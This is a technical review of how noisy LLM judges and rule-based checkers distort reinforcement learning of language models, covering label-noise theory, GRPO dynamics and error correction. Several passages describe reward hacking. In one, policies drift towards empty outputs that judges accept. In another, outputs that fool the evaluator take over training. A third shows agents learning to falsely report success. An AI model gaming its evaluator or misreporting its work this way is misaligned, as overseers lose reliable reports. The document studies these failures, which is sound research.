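Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have several correct ratings. Whether a comment is toxic may depend on the culture of the reader, and people can reasonably differ over whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one. They trace variation in human ratings to three causes:

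- people interpret the item or the instructions differently
- people's attention lapses
- the form asks for one option when the rater considers more than one reasonable

Only a lapse of attention is an error in the ordinary sense. When both "yes" and "no" are defensible, neither verdict is false, so the item doesn't belong in a true or false positive rate.

Evaluators usually validate judges by collecting several human ratings per item, reducing them to one "gold" label, and preferring the judge that matches these labels most often. This method doesn't account for items with more than one defensible rating. Suppose that 70 of 100 comments have one correct rating and the other 30 could go either way, and that human raters, forced to choose, call all 30 "not toxic". Judge A rates all 70 clear comments correctly but calls the 30 ambiguous ones "toxic". Judge B gets 15 of the clear comments wrong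 but calls the ambiguous ones "not toxic". Evaluators would prefer judge B because it matches 85% of the labels and judge A matches 70%, even though only judge B made indefensible ratings.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for a "response set", meaning every option they find reasonable. Alternatively, the rating form can include a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer.

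A developer may choose a judge that makes more real mistakes because it happens to resolve ambiguous cases the way the annotators did. During training, that judge rewards one reading of each ambiguous case, and the policy shifts towards that reading. The shift is harmful only if the developer didn't want that reading.

The toxicity experiment does not show that a weak policy's outputs are more ambiguous than a strong one's. People could probably disagree about how to rate a muddled answer that half addresses the question, but they have little room to disagree about an answer on the wrong subject. A good answer may still divide people over its length or tone. If ambiguity peaks anywhere, it is more likely to peak among middling outputs than among the worst.

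### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Checkers can reject a correct answer because of how the policy wrote it. To measure how often this happens, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of over 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 answers that had passed the basic format check, which requires a final answer inside a marked box. Two language models then regraded these answers and both accepted 87,000 of them (38.5%). A manual check of 200 of those found only one that was wrong.

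This figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the share of correct answers that were rejected, which would also depend on how many correct answers the checker accepted. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

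Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to correct these errors by checking only the answers that the rule-based checker has rejected. They then trained two policies with GRPO, with and without TinyV, on 5,000 questions where the checker had made such errors. TinyV raised the average score over four benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

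Most of this gain came from one benchmark, which the team built from problems whose answers are hard to check, and on which Qwen2.5-7B improved by 10 points. On the other three benchmarks, its average rose by only 0.2 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's by 1.6. However, the rule-based checker also graded those three, and it may have missed the same kinds of improvement as in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gain of 2.3 points on six standard benchmarks when they backed up a rule-based checker with a model. Longer training did not close the gap, so false rejections seem to lower the performance a policy reaches as well as slow its learning.

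Early in training, policies with poor formatting appear to lose more of the training signal. Xu and colleagues' checker marked all eight of the policy's attempts wrong on 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so on only 35%. On the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had succeeded at least once, but GRPO got no training signal from that success. The gap narrowed later in training.

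Part of that pattern is arithmetic and would appear even if the policy's formatting never changed. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct answers. If only one of eight answers is correct, there is a 20% chance that the checker rejects it and accepts no correct answer. If six are correct, the chance that it rejects all six is about 1 in 16,000, assuming the errors are independent. Often they are not. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a checker's failures were strongly correlated across eight answers to the same problem, though a shared level of difficulty may explain some of the correlation. A checker that cannot match correct answers to a particular reference answer may reject all of them, however many there are.

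There is also direct evidence that poor formatting harms training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of models without prior instruction training, found that adding format rules to the reward can harm the final result, particularly for models that struggle with the format at the start. The 38.5% figure excludes the worst formatting failures, because Xu and colleagues considered only properly boxed answers. But formatting problems can be short-lived. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a model without instruction training produced mostly well-formatted answers when given a suitable prompt, and it quickly learned the format from a reward for correctness alone.

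Stronger models create a different problem. Huang and colleagues tested rule-based checkers on answers from several models and found an average TPR of 86%. With one of these checkers, TPR averaged 92% for the two reasoning models, which was lower than for the weaker models. They explain that strong models solve problems whose answers are complicated to write down, and rules fail to match these answers. TPR also depended heavily on the problems, falling to 78% on a harder mathematics set and below 60% on general science questions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based checker matters most in training when answers are hard to verify, and less on competition problems, where many answers are plain numbers.

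An evaluator may mark a weak policy's correct answers wrong because they are badly formatted, a problem the policy can soon learn to fix. With a strong policy, the evaluator may make this mistake because the answers themselves are complicated, which the policy can do less about.

### Empty and degenerate text

According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, some LLM judges accept empty or contentless outputs, and in several training runs the evaluator rewarded the policy for drifting towards such outputs until its real performance collapsed.

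## What the theory of label noise says, and where it stops applying

Research on learning from wrong labels is decades older than language models. It usually studies a classifier that learns to sort inputs into two classes from labelled examples, some of which have flipped labels. An evaluator's verdicts fit this setting. Each of the policy's outputs is an input, its true label is "correct" or "wrong", and the evaluator's verdict is the possibly flipped label.

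Theorists distinguish three kinds of noise, each more general than the one before:

- In *symmetric* noise, every label flips with the same probability.
- In *class-conditional* noise, the probability depends on the true label. For an evaluator, correct outputs flip with probability 1 − TPR and wrong ones with probability FPR, so these are random errors.
- In *instance-dependent* noise, the probability also varies from input to input, as it does with output-dependent errors.

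*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) worked out the class-conditional case, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extended the theory to instance-dependent noise. Both papers assume that the two flip probabilities sum to less than one, which for an evaluator means that J is positive. The 2016 paper assumes this at every input.

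### When the best classifier survives

Take a single input whose true label is positive with probability p, and suppose either label flips with probability f. The observed label is positive if a positive label stays put or a negative one flips:

observed p = (1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed p − 1/2 = (1 − 2f) × (p − 1/2)

The best classifier labels an input positive when p is above one half. When f is below one half, the factor (1 − 2f) is positive, so the observed probability is on the same side of one half as the true one, and the best classifier is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones. This holds even if f varies across inputs, because the calculation deals with one input at a time. Where f is above one half, the factor is negative and the best guess reverses.

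Suppose 80% of a policy's outputs are short answers and 20% are long arguments, and a classifier learns from an evaluator's verdicts to predict which kind is usually correct. The table includes a milder and a more severe case for the long arguments.

| Kind of output | Actually correct | Flip probability | Accepted | Best guess from the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 90% | 10% | 82% | correct |
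| Long arguments, milder case | 20% | 40% | 44% | wrong |
| Long arguments, severe case | 20% | 60% | 56% | correct |

In the severe case the classifier's guess about the long arguments is wrong, although only 20% of all verdicts are flipped. If 45% of verdicts were flipped at random across both kinds, the evaluator would accept 54% of the short answers and 47% of the long arguments, and the classifier's guesses about both would still be right. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a learner picks up the wrong rule.

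Even where the result applies, it describes only what happens with unlimited data, and noise makes data less useful. Menon and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2f) times its excess error on noisy ones, where f is the highest probability that any example's label is flipped. That factor is 5 when f is 40% and 50 when f is 49%. The classifier must also be flexible enough to represent the best rule. For linear classifiers, Menon and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that symmetric noise can make a large family of standard methods do no better than random guessing.

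Finally, one half is the only cut-off that the noise leaves unchanged. A developer who wants to keep outputs that are at least 90% likely to be correct would need a cut-off of 0.9 − 0.8f on the acceptance probability, which requires knowing f for each output.

If the evaluator's two error rates differ, the cut-off moves. Natarajan and colleagues show that the best classifier on class-conditional noise calls an input positive when

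p > (1/2 − FPR) / J

The language model that graded MATH-500 had an FPR of 33.6% and a J of about 0.50, which lowers the cut-off from 50% to 33%. If the FPR is above one half, the cut-off is negative and the classifier labels every answer correct. Qwen2.5-72B's FPR was above one half when it judged Qwen3-32B's answers, since it accepted 83% of the wrong ones.

A policy can still learn from such a judge, because GRPO compares outputs with each other and needs only a positive J when the noise is class-conditional. Menon and colleagues prove that some kinds of noise that peak on borderline cases also preserve the ranking. This guarantee does not extend to output-dependent errors in general, because the evaluator may accept one kind of wrong output more often than it accepts correct ones.

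### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the TPR and FPR can remove the bias from class-conditional noise. Let the true reward be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A correct output earns TPR on average and a wrong one FPR, so

average observed reward = FPR + J × true reward

Solving for the true reward suggests replacing each observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

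This quantity averages to the true reward. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, an acceptance becomes 1.125 and a rejection becomes −0.125. Correct outputs then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. Natarajan and colleagues derived the general version, which corrects any bounded loss function. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that a corrected loss can be negative even if the original never is.

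The correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero because it divides by J. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, J is 0.1, and the corrected reward is 5.5 for an acceptance and −4.5 for a rejection. The average still equals the true reward, but individual rewards are far from it. Their variance for a correct output is 24.75, compared with 0.14 for the better evaluator, so a developer would need about 176 times as many verdicts to estimate the true reward equally well.

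Mistakes in estimating J also matter more when J is small. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of labelled examples needed to estimate J to within a given percentage grows as 1/J². The paper uses 747 correct and 747 incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, which is enough, by its bound, to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. For a reward model with a J of 0.46, that is an error of up to 23.5%. If J were 0.1, the estimate might have the wrong sign, and the correction would then train the policy towards wrong answers.

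### The correction in GRPO

Applying this formula to the rewards has no effect in GRPO, because normalising the scores within each group cancels any shift or positive rescaling they all share.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections, which Gupta and Joshi say are applied after the normalisation. The "backward" correction is the formula above. The "forward" correction needs only the rate of false rejections. Subtracting the TPR from each observed reward shows why. Correct outputs then average zero and wrong ones average −J, so the policy moves in the right direction without any division by J. To estimate the false rejection rate during training, a small language model rechecks some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected.

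In one test, where a checker rejected some correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the correction improved on the rule-based reward by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They flipped correct rewards at random and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.33% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.69%.

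| FPR | False rejections | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.11% | 71.78% | 60.11% | 70.55% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.40% | 71.17% | 59.84% | 71.04% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.92% | 70.58% | 52.99% | 68.51% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.21% | 68.31% | 50.18% | 54.66% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.38% | 56.34% | 34.98% | 38.53% |

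The correction helped in every row, but the reason is less clear. Subtracting the group's mean removes the FPR from the formula, and El Mansouri and colleagues used one J for all prompts, so their correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. A developer could get the same result without knowing the error rates, by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. This scaling may also explain why the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on clean rewards in three rows, since removing bias alone would not. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

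For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also replaced the standard deviation of the observed rewards with an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. With an FPR of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 75.73% to 77.88%, close to the 78.38% it reached with clean rewards.

The next experiments used real reward models with estimated error rates. On GSM8K, the corrections added between 2.3 and 6.7 points. Another version corrected the rewards but kept the usual normalisation, which should make it equivalent to no correction. With one reward model, this version scored 72.82%, while the uncorrected version scored 76.47%. That 3.65-point gap is larger than most of the gains from the real reward models, so some of those gains could be due to chance.

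El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates on artificial mistakes, which they made by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. A reward model may catch such errors more easily than a policy's own mistakes. Its error rate on the policy's mistakes can also change during training, but the correction uses one fixed estimate throughout.

### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

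Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on errors that were not random. They were responding to claims that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. One study that made this claim had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers from the same model. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of these supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the original reference listed only one of several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

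Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose. It was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were. With all references wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified algorithms with half the references wrong, including the forward correction with the true noise rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO on the same noisy data.

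A single question with a wrong reference answer shows why. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time, the reference answer 40% of the time and other wrong answers 30% of the time. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 57% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.57. On a correctly labelled question with the same mix of answers, J is 1. Pooling the two questions gives a TPR of 50%, an FPR of 29% and a J of 0.21.

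A correction based on the pooled rates treats J as positive everywhere, so it can change the size of the training signal on the mislabelled question but not its direction. The mislabelled question is the severe case of the two-region example, because every correct answer to it is marked wrong.

The policy also learned the wrong references easily. Its average reward was 149% higher on wrong references than on clean ones, because it already tended to give those answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The trained model did slightly better than the starting model with one attempt per problem, but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when both had several attempts.

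Real labelling errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently help here either, and it made one model clearly worse.

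Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that the effect of a wrong reference answer depends heavily on whether the policy ever produces that answer. If it doesn't, the checker rejects all the policy's answers and the question is merely wasted. They call such labels inactive. If the policy does produce the wrong answer, GRPO reinforces it, and the label is active. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of label. The active labels were wrong answers that the model had just generated. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 24.8%.

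| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The model improved by more than 11 points with 90% inactive labels, even though it could learn from only 80 problems. With 90% active labels, it ended up below its starting point.

At noise levels between 30% and 70%, it made little difference to these averages whether the wrong labels were active or inactive. One possible reason is that training on correctly labelled problems also helps with mislabelled ones. With half the labels wrong, accuracy on both groups rose together at first, and the mislabelled group fell behind later. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, active labels did more harm than inactive ones. At 70% noise, the average was 46.7% with active labels and 54.7% with inactive labels.

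A wrong label can therefore harm one policy but not another, depending on the mistakes each tends to make. Classical noise theory does not account for this because it assumes the learner does not produce the inputs.

### Learners that choose their own inputs

In the classical setting, the inputs stay the same whatever the classifier learns. If noise reverses the best guess for 1% of inputs, the classifier gets that 1% wrong, and the noise causes no further errors. But a policy produces its own inputs, and training makes the highly scored ones more common.

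Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct, 49% are ordinary mistakes and 1% are a special kind of mistake that fools the evaluator. The evaluator accepts 90% of the correct outputs, 10% of the ordinary mistakes and 95% of the special ones. At the start its FPR is 11.7% and its J is 0.78, which looks healthy. Suppose the policy then goes through repeated rejection sampling, and each round of fine-tuning reproduces the accepted outputs exactly. The ordinary mistakes almost vanish within a few rounds, but the ratio of special mistakes to correct outputs grows by a factor of 95/90 each round. Special mistakes make up 3% of outputs after 10 rounds, half after about 72 and more than 98% after 150. By then J has fallen to −0.05, even though the evaluator's acceptance rate for each kind of output never changed.

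Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalized this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, an agent moves between states and tries to maximize its reward, but the reward it observes can differ from the true reward. For example, a sensor fault might show the maximum reward in a state whose true reward is low. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning does badly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions and even if the agent tries to allow for the corruption. A few corrupted states can cause nearly the worst possible outcome.

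One of their partial remedies is to add randomness to the agent's choices so that it optimises less hard. Suppose one option has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, nine have an observed and true reward of 0.9, and all the others are worse. An agent that takes the option with the highest observed reward gets a true reward of 0, while one that picks at random from the top ten gets 0.81 on average. Another remedy is to give the agent richer information about the true reward, for example from human demonstrations, which can sometimes solve the problem completely.

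These results prove that a flawed reward can mislead a capable optimiser, and that the share of states with wrong rewards is a poor predictor of the eventual damage. They do not prove that weak policies get trapped in a range of low quality where training on the evaluator's verdicts keeps them weak or makes them weaker. In the model, the observed reward for a state does not depend on how good the agent is, and the danger grows with the agent's ability to search, so a weak agent may never find the corrupted states.

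A second theory, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), deals directly with feedback loops, in which a model changes the data it will later learn from. A bank's credit model, for instance, affects who gets a loan and therefore who repays. The usual response is to retrain on the new data, but the retrained model then changes the data again. A model is *stable* if it stays the same when retrained on the data it gives rise to.

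Repeated retraining does not always converge. In one toy example, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, even though always predicting one half would give the lowest squared error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining does converge if the data reacts weakly enough to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition as

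ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data changes. If the condition holds, retraining reaches the same stable point wherever it starts. If any of the assumptions fails, this is not guaranteed.

Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, training minimizes half the squared error, and the average outcome is 1 + εθ. Then γ and β are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0, θ goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2 if ε is 0.5. If ε is 1.5, it goes to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keeps growing.

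Retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable point is the worst possible model whenever ε is above γ/(2β), with each model judged on the data it gives rise to. If ε is also below γ/β, retraining reliably converges to that worst model. For example, when γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to zero, where the true loss, −0.25 × θ², is highest.

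Repeated rejection sampling resembles this kind of retraining, since each round fits the policy to data from the previous one. GRPO is less similar because its updates account for how changing the policy changes the outputs. Its problem is that it optimizes the observed reward. Large language models also lack the sharply curved loss that the theorem requires, so the condition does not guarantee that their training will settle.

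The theorem helps show what a trap would require. In a trap, a policy that starts weak stays weak, even though a stronger one would improve under the same evaluator. This is impossible if retraining leads to the same stable point from every start, so a trap can exist only where the theorem's condition fails. An evaluator that becomes more accurate as the policy improves could make it fail, because a small change in the policy would then change both the outputs and the reliability of their labels. But the theorem doesn't establish that a trap follows, since training might still settle at a single point or keep alternating, as in the toy example.

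## When quality-dependent error becomes a trap

Whether an evaluator can trap a weak policy under GRPO depends on how the policy changes in response to the evaluator's errors. Rad and colleagues worked this out for a single prompt with fixed error rates.

### Fixed error rates

Let p be the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong. The speed at which p changes follows in four steps:

1. The evaluator accepts a share a = TPR − J × p of all outputs, so the scores have a mean of a and a standard deviation of σ = √(a × (1 − a)).
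2. A correct output then has an average advantage of J × p/σ, and a wrong one has an average advantage of −J × (1 − p)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.
3. The gap has most effect when the policy produces both kinds of output. On average, an update changes the log-odds of a wrong output by −p(1 − p) × J/σ, multiplied by the learning rate η.
4. A given change in log-odds shifts p most when p is near one half, which brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time.

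The result is

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong outputs die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong outputs take over. Rad and colleagues also extend the law to many kinds of correct and wrong output, which adds another positive factor that affects only the speed of change.

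They summarise the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J stays above zero, errors delay the policy but don't change where it ends up. Their rule of thumb is that halving J doubles the number of steps. By this rule, training with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 should take 1.25 times as long as with a perfect evaluator. The delay is longer for a weak policy, because errors also raise σ. By the full equation, a policy that is right 5% of the time learns at half the speed it would with a perfect evaluator.

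Rad and colleagues tested the law by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They treated unit-test verdicts as the truth and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the trained model solved on the first attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

| J | FPR | False rejections | Solved after training |
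|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The two rows with a J of 0.3 show how little precision matters here. If the model solved the training problems about as often as the held-out ones, the evaluator with an FPR of 70% started with a precision of 17%. The other had a precision of 100% because it accepted no wrong answers. The policy improved in both cases, by 1.8 and 3.2 points respectively.

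Rad and colleagues relate the gap between these two rows to their late-training results, but those results favour the evaluator that never rejects a correct output. The law explains the order better at the start of training. For a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 2.3 times as large for the evaluator that never accepts a wrong output.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own filtered programs and, by changing only the filter, identified precision as the variable that mattered. The two results are compatible despite their apparent disagreement about precision, because filtering helps whenever J is positive. A filter with low precision can still improve a very weak policy, and one with higher precision improves it faster.

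Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the two error rates separately on another coding task. The best average reward during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, and still 0.864 with 30% false rejections and 50% false acceptances, where J is 0.2. With both rates at 50%, where J is zero, it was 0.781, but this figure is hard to interpret because a separate penalty for bad formatting still gave the policy something to learn from.

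At a J of −0.1, the policy collapsed almost completely, and much faster than the law predicts. It should have declined only about a third as fast as the policy with an FPR of 70% improved. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the policy deteriorated, it wrote longer answers, which ran past the length limit and automatically scored zero. If some of those answers would otherwise have been correct, the TPR fell as the policy got worse, which lowered J further.

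### Letting J depend on the policy

Rad and colleagues note that error rates can change during training, but they tested only fixed ones. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a comparable theory for errors that depend on the output. The extension below, including its two examples, is a new, unpublished calculation.

Write q for the share of correct outputs, so that q = 1 − p, and let TPR and FPR depend on q. The law becomes

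dq/dt = η × (J(q)/σ(q)) × q² × (1 − q)²

The policy improves where J(q) is positive and gets worse where J(q) is negative. This assumes that policies with the same q make the same mix of mistakes, which is a considerable simplification.

In example A, the evaluator recognises correct outputs better as the policy improves, perhaps because better policies format their answers better:

TPR = 0.4 + 0.5q, FPR = 0.5, J = 0.5q − 0.1

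J is zero when q is 0.2. Take a policy that is right 15% of the time and fine-tune it on its accepted outputs, assuming that it reproduces them exactly. Its TPR is 0.475, so the new share of correct outputs is

(0.475 × 0.15) / (0.475 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.144

When a policy is right 25% of the time, the evaluator's TPR is 0.525 and the policy's accuracy rises to about 25.9%. A policy that starts below the 20% threshold gets slightly worse instead. In both cases each change makes the next one larger, so a policy below the threshold is trapped.

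In example B, the evaluator misses more mistakes as the policy improves:

TPR = 0.8, FPR = 0.3 + 0.6q, J = 0.5 − 0.6q

J is now positive for weak policies and reaches zero when q is about 0.83. Policies below that level improve and policies above it get worse, so they all end up near it.

| Example | Start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 14.4% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
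| A | 25% | 25.9% | 52.5% | 99.2% |
| B | 5% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 80.7% |
| B | 95% | 94.6% | 90.4% | 86.6% |

A zero crossing of J is a threshold if J goes from negative to positive as the policy improves, and a plateau if J goes from positive to negative. The crossing points are the same under GRPO as under rejection sampling, but the policy moves at different speeds. In example A, if the policy is getting worse, its decline under GRPO slows as its correct outputs become rare.

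Example B has more support in the literature. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept more of strong models' wrong answers, and *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes why training should have the same effect. When a model learns from its own accepted outputs, the errors that the evaluator can detect disappear and the rest remain.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) observed this when Qwen-1.5-7B trained on its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, with the much larger Qwen-1.5-72B as a fixed judge. On some questions, the model's answers converged on a wrong one that the judge accepted. When correct labels replaced the judge, the model's answers stayed as varied as before. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves that, for simpler models, if the evaluator has a small bias, repeated retraining helps at first and then stalls or does harm, because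 the model converges on what the evaluator mistakenly scores as correct. The model reaches the same end point wherever it starts, so this is a plateau with no threshold in starting quality.

The closest published result to example A comes from *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), in which Hwang and Hwang studied models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer. They found that, within a certain range of settings, the initial policy determines the outcome.

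### What has to be true for a trap

The argument that a weak policy can be trapped by its evaluator rests on four premises:

1. J rises as the policy improves on the same prompts.
2. J is zero or negative while the policy is weak.
3. The evaluator's scores decide which way the policy moves.
4. Nothing else carries the policy past the threshold.

The words "on the same prompts" are important, because J can rise with q across prompts without rising on any one of them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a simple model of a judge without a reference answer. The judge solves the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it solves the question with probability c, and its mistakes spread evenly over the other options among k possible answers, then

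TPR = c, FPR = (1 − c)/(k − 1)

J is therefore positive only when c is above 1/k, the chance of guessing right. Hard questions have a low c, and policies also do badly on them, so J and q tend to be low together. But q does not appear in the formula for J, so J stays the same when the policy improves on a hard question. If J is negative, the judge will make the policy worse however high q is.

In this model, J can depend on the policy in at least two ways. One is that a judge may find a question easier after reading a good attempt at it. On graduate-level science questions, Chen and colleagues estimated Claude Haiku's competence at 0.69 from its grading and 0.54 from its own answers, although they don't consider the first figure reliable. If better policies write more helpful reasoning, c rises with q, as example A requires.

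The judge may also share some of the policy's mistakes. J then equals c minus the probability that the judge's answer matches the policy's wrong answer. Training on the judge's verdicts tends to remove the mistakes the judge doesn't share, so this probability should rise over time and J should fall, as in example B. A model that judges its own outputs is a special case, because any improvement in the policy also improves the judge.

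Evidence for a J at or below zero is strongest on hard multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet judge answers to research-level mathematics questions with five options. Sonnet solved 26.7% of them itself, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. When it scored a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, it ranked them in the right order 48.9% of the time, giving a J of −0.02. Four other judges ranged from 31% to 57% on the same task, though their figures also include comparisons between different questions.

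Judges may also push a failing policy in the wrong direction even when J isn't negative. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that reported success after failing their task. Judges had trouble telling these false successes from real ones, with a pairwise accuracy of at most 65% on one benchmark. They also rated false successes above honest failures in 70% to 82% of comparisons. Both kinds of run are failures, so this preference doesn't affect J at first. But if a policy rarely succeeds, GRPO mostly compares failures with each other. The policy would then learn to fake success, which raises the FPR before it has learned to do the task.

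The main objection to the second premise is that weak models' errors are usually easier to catch. J tends to be highest for the weakest policies when the evaluator is a general-purpose judge or an incomplete test suite. Even poor evaluators often have a positive J. The worst reward model that El Mansouri and colleagues measured accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23.3% of correct ones, for a J of 0.24. However, the wrong programs contained artificial bugs rather than a policy's own mistakes.

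A trap therefore arises only in special circumstances, such as when the judge can't solve questions that have few options, or when a checker rejects badly formatted correct answers and also accepts many wrong ones. If the checker rejects some correct answers but never accepts wrong ones, J approaches zero but doesn't go below it.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge with a negative J controls the optimisation. Their system revised the model's written instructions without changing its weights, and kept a revision only if the judge scored it higher. On the mathematics task, the judge ranked answers to the same question correctly 42.5% of the time, equivalent to a J of −0.15. The final instructions scored 0.238, compared with 0.350 when the system kept revisions at random and 0.363 when an exact checker decided which to keep.

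This supports the claim that such a judge does harm, but with only two runs per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain. It doesn't demonstrate a trap, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether a stronger starting agent would have improved under the same judge. A positive J also did not guarantee success. On factual questions, a judge that ranked 73.5% of pairs correctly led to instructions that scored 0.825, compared with 0.875 for random choice, though the scores of individual runs overlapped.

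The third premise often fails in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. GRPO's clipping may amplify habits the model already has, the model may have seen the test problems before, or stronger models may benefit for some other reason. In Chaudhry's experiment, by contrast, coin-flip rewards made a model much worse, so a model can improve or get worse when J is zero.

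Exceptions also occur at higher values of J. According to Gupta and Joshi, Yan and colleagues found that judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than when it started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. On a balanced set of answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. J may have been much lower on the outputs the policy produced during training, but the benchmark figure can't explain the result under the single-number law.

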